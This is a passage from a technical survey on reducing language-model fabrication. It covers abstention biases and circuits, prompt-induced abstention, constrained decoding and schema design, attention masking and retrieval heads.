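All three detectors did far better than the bias. The exact figures may be optimistic, because the researchers had already inspected these clips while developing their methods and did not run the detectors on the later 600-clip set. Setting a threshold on the end token's margin left invented text in 89.8 percent of non-speech clips, which is hard to reconcile with the other results because this rule is the same as a bias at the first step. The bias also affects later steps, which may explain some of the gap.

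For language models, Nguyen and colleagues looked for a better signal inside the network. The vector that produces the logits is a sum of outputs from attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. The margin therefore splits into a contribution from each component. To find which components mattered, they attached an adjustable gate to each candidate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, a median of 5.2 percent of a model's components.

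The components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted later and often failed to reverse the decision. One benchmark question asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels it unanswerable, but Llama 3B replied that they could. The margin in favor of answering was 7.94, and a single feed-forward block contributed 8.27. A constant bias toward abstention would have had to exceed 7.94 to stop that reply.

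Strengthening the abstention components had the same trade-off as adding a logit bias. Multiplying their outputs by up to three lowered the fabrication rate from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but the model also declined to answer more answerable questions (41.5 percent, up from 32.0 percent).

The names of the two groups only roughly describe what the components do. Deleting the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often. About 32 percent of decisions switched from abstaining to answering, and only 3 percent switched the other way. The sorting rule compares a component's contribution on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component that always pushes towards answering, but pushes harder on unanswerable questions, counts as promoting abstention.

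The contributions are useful regardless of what they are called. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on them to decide whether the model should answer. Compared with the unbiased margin, the classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2 to 81.4 percent and reduced the share of answerable questions that the model declined from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. They did not compare it with the best constant bias, so part of these gains may come from a better threshold. But the average AUROC also rose from 0.782 to 0.864, and a constant bias cannot change AUROC. An operator could use such a classifier to apply a large bias to the questions it flags and none to the rest.

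Hasanov and colleagues' main method also adapts to the question. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal vector into a few active features, to find features linked to abstaining and to answering. They then strengthened the first kind and weakened the second, with more force when the abstention features were already active. On UNK-VQA this reached a harmonic mean of 38.7. The paper's main comparison sets it against a bias of 1, which scored 36.3, but a bias of 2 scored 38.0, so the advantage over a well-chosen constant was small. (Picking the bias after seeing the test scores does favour the bias.)

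On another benchmark, the constant bias did better than the adaptive method when the correct answer was missing from the list of options. With a bias of 1, the model both answered the original question correctly and declined the altered one in 37.5 percent of pairs, compared with 30.2 percent for the adaptive method.

### Abstention caused by the offered option

These methods assume a fixed prompt, but changing the prompt can also move the threshold. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic problems in which they had to judge a conclusion true or false. The revised paper tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Every problem in the main test had a definite answer, but when the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time and average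 accuracy fell by 19.8 points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 23.2 percent on one of the two problem sets. On ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

When the researchers replaced the abstention label with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it nearly as often, and in one reply a model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". A fixed list of abstention tokens would miss such replies, so an operator who offers options needs to add whatever label the model uses to decline.

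Ling and colleagues reran the models on the declined problems without the extra option to find out how many they could solve. The models got about 66 percent right, where guessing would give 50. If a model can solve a share k of these problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 66 percent implies that the models could have solved about 32 percent of the problems they declined. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always responded that the problem was unanswerable.

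The other two-thirds may reflect real uncertainty. The models abstained more on problems with longer proofs, which is consistent with real difficulty. The option was also useful for problems with no answer, where the models correctly chose "Unknown" 85.1 percent of the time. Tests of open models suggest that the excess abstention comes partly from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, the tuned versions abstained more than the untuned ones, but the gap nearly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

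Removing the option works like a token mask, as does a schema that allows only "true" or "false". Suppose an operator has 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable problems like these. With the option, the models would decline about 345 of the answerable problems and 851 of the unanswerable ones. Without it, the operator would gain about 228 correct answers, but also 117 wrong ones and 851 fabrications. A moderate negative bias might recover some of the correct answers with fewer errors and fabrications, though Ling and colleagues did not test one. The operator would have to tune it on the final prompt, because adding or removing an option changes the margins.

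## Restricting answers to a fixed format or list

Software that reads a model's output often needs it in an exact form, such as one name from a list or a record in JSON. An operator can ask for that form in the prompt, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding enforces the form by computing a new token mask at every step, so the model can only write text that fits a list, a schema (a description of the fields a record must contain) or a grammar (rules for building valid text). This controls the form of an answer but not its truth, and it can prevent the model from writing a true answer.

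### From a schema to a token mask

Suppose a form has one field, "sentiment", whose value must be "positive", "negative" or "mixed". At each step, the software masks any token that would make it impossible to complete a valid form. The opening brace, field name and colon are therefore fixed, and the model chooses only the value. Once it has written "pos", it can only finish the word "positive".

Tokens often end in the middle of a grammar's symbols, so the software has to track partial symbols too. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for computer arithmetic, in which the next operator can be "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor". After the model has written "bv", the parser, which tracks complete symbols, still requires an operator. The lexer, which tracks the unfinished symbol, has narrowed the options to those three, so the next token must begin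 with "a", "l" or "o". Checking the whole vocabulary this way at every step would be slow, so *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method that does much of the computation before generation starts.

The probabilities of the remaining tokens no longer add up to one, so the softmax rescales them. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call their original sum the feasible mass, written α. If p is a permitted token's probability before masking, its new probability is

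q = p / α

If the permitted tokens together held 80 percent of the probability before masking, each one's probability grows by a quarter, whereas if they held 1 percent, it grows a hundredfold. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is ln(1/α) for this step, where α is the permitted tokens' original share of the probability. It is about 0.2 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

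The feasible mass can be low even when the mask hasn't changed the answer. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model that must reply in JSON gives most of its probability to "Ok" as the first token, so the feasible mass there is close to zero. Forcing it to start with a brace instead doesn't restrict which answer follows. A low feasible mass at the value of a field is more worrying, because it means the model gave most of its probability to tokens that the format doesn't allow there.

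### How masking changes whole answers

The mask preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens within each step, but over several steps it can change the relative probabilities of complete answers. Suppose someone asks a weak model in which city colonists threw tea into the harbour in 1773. Without the mask, the model begins with "New" 60 percent of the time and "Boston" 40 percent. After "New", it continues with "York" 95 percent of the time and "Haven" 5 percent. The operator's list of permitted answers includes Boston and New Haven but not New York.

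| Answer | Without a mask | Without a mask, discarding unlisted answers | With a mask at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 57% | – | 0% |
| New Haven | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| Boston | 40% | 93% | 40% |

At the first step, the mask permits both "New" and "Boston", because each can begin a listed answer. At the second step, the mask blocks "York" because New York is not on the list, so "Haven" receives all the probability. New Haven rises from 3 to 60 percent because the model gave "New" a high probability as the start of "New York", and greedy decoding would choose New Haven every time.

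In general, the mask divides the probability of a permitted answer by the feasible mass at every step along its path:

masked probability = original probability / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. New Haven's path has feasible masses of 1 and 0.05, so its probability is 0.03/0.05, or 60 percent. Boston's is 0.4/1. The largest increases go to answers whose paths run through steps where the model wanted something else.

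Özgü and colleagues show a stronger distortion with five-digit strings of zeros and ones. Their grammar permits 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model assigns every string the same probability, each of the 17 valid strings should appear with probability 1/17. With step-by-step masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time. The remaining digits must then also be 0, so 00000 appears half the time.

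An exact correction would multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the unmodified model, continuing from that token, would finish with a valid output. In the tea example, this multiplies "New" by 0.05 and "Boston" by 1, which restores the 7 and 93 percent. Real outputs have too many possible continuations to calculate this chance exactly. One method, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict the chance from the state of the parser and lexer. On average, this cut the divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what masking alone produced, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The correction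 restores the model's preferences among valid answers, so it helps accuracy only if those preferences are good.

### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that a mask can be harmless despite this distortion. They hold the prompt and any reasoning before the answer fixed, and assume that the constraint permits the correct answer, so the formula above applies to it. Every feasible mass is greater than zero and at most 1, so dividing by their product cannot lower the probability of sampling the correct answer. That probability rises if the mask removes any token that had nonzero probability along the correct answer's path.

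The tea example satisfies the theorem. Boston has a 40 percent probability with or without the mask, because the extra probability for New Haven came entirely from New York, which was also wrong. The theorem compares the mask with the unmodified model, not with the 93 percent that an exact correction would give.

The proof concerns sampling, but most of the paper's experiments used greedy decoding, for which there is a simpler argument. If unrestricted greedy decoding would have produced the correct answer in a permitted form, each token of that answer already had the highest logit at its step, and it still does after other tokens are removed.

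However, the same formula applies to every false answer the constraint permits. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, a wrong one 10 percent and "I don't know" 60 percent. A mask that forbids "I don't know" raises the right answer to 75 percent and the wrong one to 25 percent, so accuracy and the rate of false statements both more than double. "No harm" therefore refers only to the chance of a correct answer.

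Nguyen, Silva and colleagues tested the idea on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of four names, then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON alone raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of ten models. Enforcing an answer of exactly four letters helped more. It raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6 to 71.0 percent, and this 17.4-point gain was the largest the paper reports. For the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, a model had correctly worked out the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", which the constraint changed to "aady". The gain came from the operator specifying the answer's correct length in the schema.

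Some larger gains depend on how strictly the test parses the output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was prompted to give its reasoning and answer together in JSON. It scored 0 percent without the constraints and 86.7 percent with them. Only 0.2 percent of the unconstrained outputs passed the parser. The test rejected JSON inside a code block, for example, even though a program could easily extract it.

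The theorem fails if the constraint excludes the correct answer, whose probability then falls to zero. This can happen by accident. For example, if an operator would accept JSON inside a code block but the schema forbids code blocks, the mask removes outputs the operator considers correct. In a small test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask permitted only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points across four models, with substitutes counted as correct if they had the right meaning.

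The result also doesn't cover masks that change the model's reasoning. When a model reasons inside a JSON field, the constraint can affect which steps it writes, which could make the final answer better or worse. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in the paper's tests, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

### Forms with no place for "no evidence"

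A required field can leave a model no way to answer truthfully when the source doesn't contain the answer. In *PhantomFill* (2026), Usman gave thirteen models social media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text. The models had to describe how people were reacting, so any specific description was a fabrication.

Usman changed only the form of the answer. In the first version, the model wrote a few sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in JSON fields that each allowed an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null (an explicit blank). The third required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation, and offered no escape value. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained fabrications, from 40 trials per cell (53 for Opus's JSON replies), with models ordered by their rate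 in prose.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
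| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that the form matters. It fabricated a reaction in one of 40 prose replies, never when the form included an escape option, and every time when the fields were required. The form can explain little of the fabrication by most of the open models, because they already fabricated in nearly every prose reply. Usman used another language model to judge the prose and simple code to score the JSON. A second judge agreed with the first on 93 percent of replies.

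In all of these runs, the schema was given in the prompt and not enforced with a token mask, so the models could ignore it, and some did. Haiku replied in prose all 40 times to explain why it couldn't fill in the form, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. These refusals were honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat them as errors.

Usman repeated the test with 20 support tickets whose phone calls had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing when it answered in prose or had an escape option, but it fabricated something in every form with required fields. It invented a customer sentiment in all 20 tickets because it had to choose from a fixed list, which had no option for a disclaimer. It typically inferred "frustrated" from details such as a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in three tickets and a quotation in none, because it could write "no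 quote available" in a text field.

The three Claude models fabricated nothing about these customers. Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90 percent of the required forms, but it refused every required form about a customer. Opus returned JSON in its own format with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could still read. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution.

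Telling models not to infer sentiment gave little protection when the output had required fields. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39 to 4 percent. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 stopped fabricating completely, and Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction. The test with required fields had only ten trials per model.

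In a separate experiment, Usman did enforce the schema with constrained decoding, on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the schema gave the models no way to decline to answer, they could complete the form only by fabricating, and they did so in 98 to 100 percent of trials. When it also permitted "insufficient_evidence" and null, they still fabricated in every trial. In about 200 trials, they never used either value for the sentiment, themes or quotation. They declined to answer 12 times on a fourth field, the level of controversy, after inventing the other three.

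Usman interprets this pattern as the models declining to use an option they could reach. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that these models were probably unlikely to choose the escape even without the mask, since they had already fabricated in 82 to 100 percent of their prose replies. The mask permitted the escape, so by the formula above it could not have lowered the escape's probability at that point in the form. Adding an honest option helps only a model that is reasonably likely to choose it. Usman did not enforce the schema on GPT-5.5 or the Claude models, so their use of the escape in the prompted runs may not carry over exactly to enforced runs.

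### The mask and the stopping rule

Similarly, an agent that uses tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, must pick the right tool when there is one and pick none when there isn't. A constraint that permits only tool names and "None" still lets the model say that no tool fits, but it also makes the model answer at once. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, separated the effect of restricting the options from the effect of answering at once by running the same prompts under three conditions. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, it had to stop at the end of the first line. The third kept the one-line limit and added a mask that permitted only the ten offered tools and "None".

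Lee tested three Qwen3 models in English and Korean on 200 queries, each in one version that offered the right tool and another that did not. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to accuracy on the queries whose correct answer was "None".

| Model and language | Stopping at one line | Adding the mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
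| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

For the smallest model in Korean, the stopping rule lowered accuracy from 64.0 to 44.0 percent and the mask brought it back to 63.5, so a comparison of only free and constrained generation would have found almost no effect. Across the experiment, the mask turned a wrong reply into a correct abstention in 698 cases. Lee found that in 545 of them, the one-line reply had contained no readable answer. Lee calls the gain a repair because the mask had mostly made unreadable replies readable.

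In four of the six rows, the combined loss was too large to attribute to chance. Accuracy on queries that needed a tool rose in all six, by 10 to 63 points. The constrained models therefore called a tool more often than under free generation, whether or not one was appropriate. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, which counted any reply that named two tools as wrong. Stopping at one line alone raised the largest model's tool selection by about 50 points, probably because it cut off explanations that mentioned several tools.

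The mask's losses seem to contradict the theorem, since the prompt was the same and "None" was permitted, but they probably arose because correct replies took forms the mask excluded. Lee's scoring accepted any free reply that contained "None" before the name of a tool. A reply that began "There is no suitable tool" and ended with "None" would count as correct, but the mask removes "There" at the first step, and the most likely remaining token may begin the name of a tool. An exploratory analysis fits this explanation. The loss on a query was unrelated to the probability the mask removed from the first token until that probability reached about 48 percent, and then rose steeply. The size of the losses may differ elsewhere, because Lee ran all three conditions on only these three models, all from one family, and used one decoding program.

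### Valid records with wrong values

A record can fit its schema and still contain values that don't match its source. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts into JSON from 5,000 sets of text passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. The highest share of correct values was 83.0 percent on passages, 67.2 percent on scans and 23.7 percent on meetings. On passages, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.9 percent of the time, but only 82.5 percent of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. In one meeting, the speakers described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded 25 to 35.

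The scoring counted only exact matches as correct, so "United States" was marked wrong if the reference answer was "American", and a list in a different order lost points. Some mismatches were therefore not hallucinations, and the gap overstates the number of false claims.

In the main runs, Singh and colleagues only described the schema in the prompt. They also tested three models on the meeting transcripts with the providers enforcing the schema. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. The share of valid outputs rose by almost 10 points for two Gemini models but fell by 6 for GPT-5.4. The drop suggests that replies hit a length limit or that the provider's enforcement was incomplete.

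*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap when models extracted data from PDF files. In one of its five domains, 90 percent of outputs were valid but only 12.5 percent of fields passed. None of the models tested produced valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields.

### Whether the prompt or the mask lowers accuracy

Several studies have found that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a fixed format. The studies disagree about how much of the loss comes from asking for the format and how much from enforcing it.

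In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with a mask. They tested six open models on three reasoning tests in four formats. The request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Structured answers were usually shorter than free-form ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. The request lowered the scores of three recent commercial models little or not at all. However, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did badly when the mask enforced formats other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points in XML, and it sometimes filled the answer field with a plan for solving the problem instead of the answer.

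Nguyen, Silva and colleagues also attribute the problem to the prompt. They found that constrained decoding did as well as or better than free decoding when the prompt matched the expected format.

By contrast, *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports large losses in accuracy from the mask. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid whether the schema was only in the prompt or enforced by the mask, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

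Masking alone should not have produced this result. If the free outputs already fitted the grammar, the mask would have left most of them unchanged. Perhaps the decoder's grammar was narrower than the validity check, for example by requiring a particular spacing or field order, or the two runs differed in some other way. Ray doesn't isolate the cause. Anyone who switches on a similar system risks a similar loss, but the result isn't evidence that removing invalid tokens makes a model worse at reading durations.

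Part of the disagreement comes from whether the form lets the model reason before it answers. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a form with a single answer field. It wrote 27, the value of 2x − 1 from an intermediate step. When it wrote a free draft before filling in the form, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised accuracy from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. Reddy and colleagues emphasize that the draft makes the form's tokens more probable, but it also lets the model work out the answer, so the gain doesn't isolate the harm done by the mask.

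Both sides recommend letting the model reason freely before it gives a structured answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that accuracy recovered whenever the model did this, whichever method enforced the structure. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. These experiments mostly used mathematics and logic problems, so they show that reasoning first reduces mistakes, but not that it stops a model from filling in a field for which it has no evidence.

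### Designing a schema

The form first needs a truthful value for every case that may arise. A required field with a fixed list needs an option such as "insufficient_evidence", and a list of complaints must be allowed to be empty. The operator should then give the model inputs without evidence and count how often it uses these options, since the open models in *PhantomFill* almost never did. A positive bias on the escape token would lower that field's commit-abstain margin, but it would also lose some correct answers, and Usman didn't test it. A form could also permit a complete refusal, like the one Opus invented, with a status and a reason in place of the usual fields.

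An explicit blank should mean something different from an absent field. Ferguson and colleagues count a value as a hallucination when the reference answer is null, and a missing field as an omission when the source has a value. A program that treats explicit blanks and absent fields alike cannot distinguish cases where the model found no evidence from cases where it skipped the question.

Reasoning should come before the answer, either as free text or in an earlier field, because a model can use only the reasoning it has already written. In a small test by Ray on four small models, 26.8 percent of answers were correct when the form had only an answer field. Adding a field for reasoning raised this to 36.5 percent, and having the models solve the problem before filling in the form raised it to 40.7 percent.

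Limits on values help if every correct answer satisfies them. Requiring four letters can correct a mistake when the answer is known to have four, but requiring profit to be non-negative makes it impossible to report a loss. Options that begin with different tokens avoid the distortion that favoured New Haven, because the model's first token then determines the whole option.

The wording of field names also needs testing, because the model reads each name before it writes the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, renamed a reasoning field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. The mask enforced the new name, while the prompt still showed the old one. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 81.3 to 89.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 60.5 to 48.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

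An operator with access to the probabilities can also record the total probability the model gave to the permitted options at the start of each value, before the mask was applied. If that total was only a few percent, the mask largely forced the value, and a person should check it against the source. This check would miss an invented value to which the model gave high probability.

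## Blocking attention to parts of the input

An operator might use an attention mask to hide an outdated document, and a researcher might use one to find out which part of a prompt an answer came from. Both have to run the model themselves, because masking changes the computation inside the network.

### The mask in the attention formula

For one attention head, the computation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)V

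Q, K and V are tables whose rows hold the query, key and value for each position in the text. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, gives a match score for every pair of positions. The number d is the length of a query or key vector, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length. The mask M contains 0 where one position may read another and minus infinity where it may not. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and multiplying these by V gives a weighted average of the values.

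In a text-generating model, the mask M already contains minus infinity for every later position. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) add a second mask to M, with minus infinity for each pair of positions they want to disconnect. A finite negative entry such as −2 would lower an attention weight without reducing it to zero, which is a form of attention steering.

Suppose a head gives three positions the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are 10, 2 and 6. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers show the effect.)

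| Intervention | Weights | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Blocking the first position before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Zeroing its weight after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Blocking before the softmax divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.4, just as a token mask divides probabilities by the feasible mass. If the blocked position had a weight of 0.01, the other weights hardly change. If it had a weight of 0.99, they grow a hundredfold, and positions that had contributed almost nothing now determine the head's entire output. Zeroing after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so the head's output is weaker than usual. Both methods therefore change the scale of what remains as well as removing the chosen information.

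Researchers sometimes use the same words for both operations. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls its method attention knockout and describes it as zeroing out connections, but its formula sets entries of M to minus infinity. Anyone repeating an experiment should follow the formula, because the two operations can give different results.

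Software can instead disable a whole head by setting all its attention weights to zero after the softmax, so that the head contributes nothing. The mask M can't do this, because a row containing only minus infinity would make the softmax divide zero by zero. Masking a document in every head stops all of them from attending to it, but they can still attend to the question. Disabling one head cuts that head off from the whole input, while the other heads can still attend to the document.

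### Choosing what to block

An operator masking a document must decide which of its tokens to hide, which later positions to hide them from, and in which layers to hide them. The operator must also decide whether the text after the document keeps its position numbers.

A mask applied in the wrong layers could appear to have no effect even though the model needs the hidden words. Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2, with 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 28, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last position from reading chosen words in a window of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Hiding the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct next word by up to 60 percent. Hiding the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. *A Mechanistic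 Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) describes blocking two layers instead of one, so that information could not leak through the layer left open.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) show that a mask's effect depends heavily on which later positions it covers. They gave 21 open models reading tests in which each prompt contained a passage, a question and four options, in that order, and the average accuracy was 69.3 percent. When they blocked only the attention from the option tokens to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.5 percent, even though the final token, where the model picks its answer, could still attend to both the passage and the options. The models apparently did much of the comparison between passage and options at the option tokens, and the final token could not make up for the loss in one step.

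Missing information explains only part of that drop. When Ok and Lee put the passage at the end of the prompt, the options could not attend to it either, because a position can't attend to later text. Accuracy in that order was 54.5 percent, nearly the same as with no passage. Accuracy with the mask was about 12 points lower than with no passage, which suggests that the mask itself disrupted the models. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) addresses this risk with controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. If the controls do as much damage as the main mask, the result provides little evidence about the hidden text.

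The network uses position numbers to determine how far apart two tokens are. When an operator deletes a document of 1,000 tokens, the text after it shifts 1,000 positions earlier. If the operator masks the document instead, that text usually keeps its position numbers, which leaves a gap of 1,000 positions in what the network can attend to.

### How hidden information still arrives

If a mask stops only some later positions from attending to a passage, information from the passage can still reach them indirectly. Suppose a prompt contains a document followed by a question. As the model processes the question, the vectors at the question's tokens take in information from the document. If the operator blocks only the answer tokens from attending to the document, those tokens can still get that information by attending to the question tokens.

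Kaduri and colleagues demonstrated this with InternVL2-76B, a vision-language model that processes a picture as image tokens placed before the text. The instruction, "describe the image", contained no information about any particular picture. When they blocked the generated tokens from reading the image tokens in every layer, the model still named prominent objects. They compared the objects it named with and without the mask using an F1 score, which is 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they share nothing. The average over 80 photographs was 0.4. Even when the mask began only after layer 40 and changed little, the score was about 0.8, mostly because of ambiguity in matching objects.

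The opposite mask blocked the instruction tokens from attending to the image but let the generated tokens attend to it directly. The score fell to 0, and the model no longer produced meaningful descriptions. Evidently, the instruction tokens had held a summary of the image that this model needed.

The same thing happens in plain text. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some information about the subject of a factual prompt had already reached the words after it. When a mask blocked this route, the correct attribute's average rank among the tokens that those later words promoted fell from 1,278th to 1,446th.

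A model may also switch routes when a mask blocks the usual one. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) first identified the route a model normally uses. They ran the model on two images with different answers and copied the vectors at the text tokens from one run into the other. If the answer changed to match the image the vectors came from, the model was getting its visual information from the text tokens. Otherwise, it was getting it directly from the image. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer followed the copied text vectors.

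| Task | Drawings of shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Saying how two objects are placed | 98% | 91% |
| Saying where an object is in the picture | 0% | 90% |

When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route, models that normally used it could keep their accuracy by using the text tokens instead. So if accuracy stays the same under a mask, the model can work without the blocked route, but it may still use that route when nothing is masked.

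The timing of a mask matters for similar reasons. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects in pictures and blocked its attention to the image only while it wrote its answer. Accuracy did not fall measurably when the model answered at once, but it did fall when the model reasoned step by step, unless the prompt or the model's own text had already stated the colours it needed for the count.

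Text that the model has already written is therefore another indirect route, but the stored vectors matter too. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same 64-token opening of an answer in two runs, then blocked the image for the rest of the answer. The block lowered accuracy by 6 points when the question's tokens had been able to read the image, and by 14 points when they had not. When the opening itself came from a run in which the question could not read the image, the losses were 16 and 36 points, respectively.

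The model first located one object, such as a yellow star, and then had to count objects of another colour in the same quarter of the picture. In free generation, when attention to the image was blocked for both the question and the answer, it tended to make a specific false claim. In one set of pictures, it answered "0" when the block began early. In another, it mostly stated that the first object was the only one there.

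To hide a passage completely, an operator has to block every later position from attending to it, in every head and layer, before the model processes any of the text that follows. The operator also has to discard any keys and values stored from an earlier run, along with any text the model wrote while it could read the passage. These steps are enough because only attention moves information between positions. A complete mask therefore has the same effect as deleting the passage and keeping the original position numbers for the remaining text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, implemented masking this way and verified on a Llama model that the result matched an explicit mask.

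### Disabling the heads that find evidence

When a model loses access to evidence, it can abstain, answer from memory or invent something. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) disabled particular attention heads and observed the model inventing something. To find these heads, they hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They counted how often each head gave its highest attention to the token in the hidden sentence that the model was copying at that moment. Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads did this for more than a tenth of the sentence, and they called these retrieval heads.

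One hidden sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of all attention heads, brought every tested model's score below 50 out of 100, while disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

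In Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23 percent. It hardly affected benchmark questions that the model answered at once, presumably from memory, but when the model reasoned step by step with the heads disabled, it overlooked information in the question and made up substitutes. Retrieval heads may also contribute to ordinary hallucinations. When unmodified models invented the hidden sentence, these heads were mostly attending to the first token of the input, which carries little information. This is only a correlation, since the heads might have attended to the first token because the model had already failed to find the sentence.

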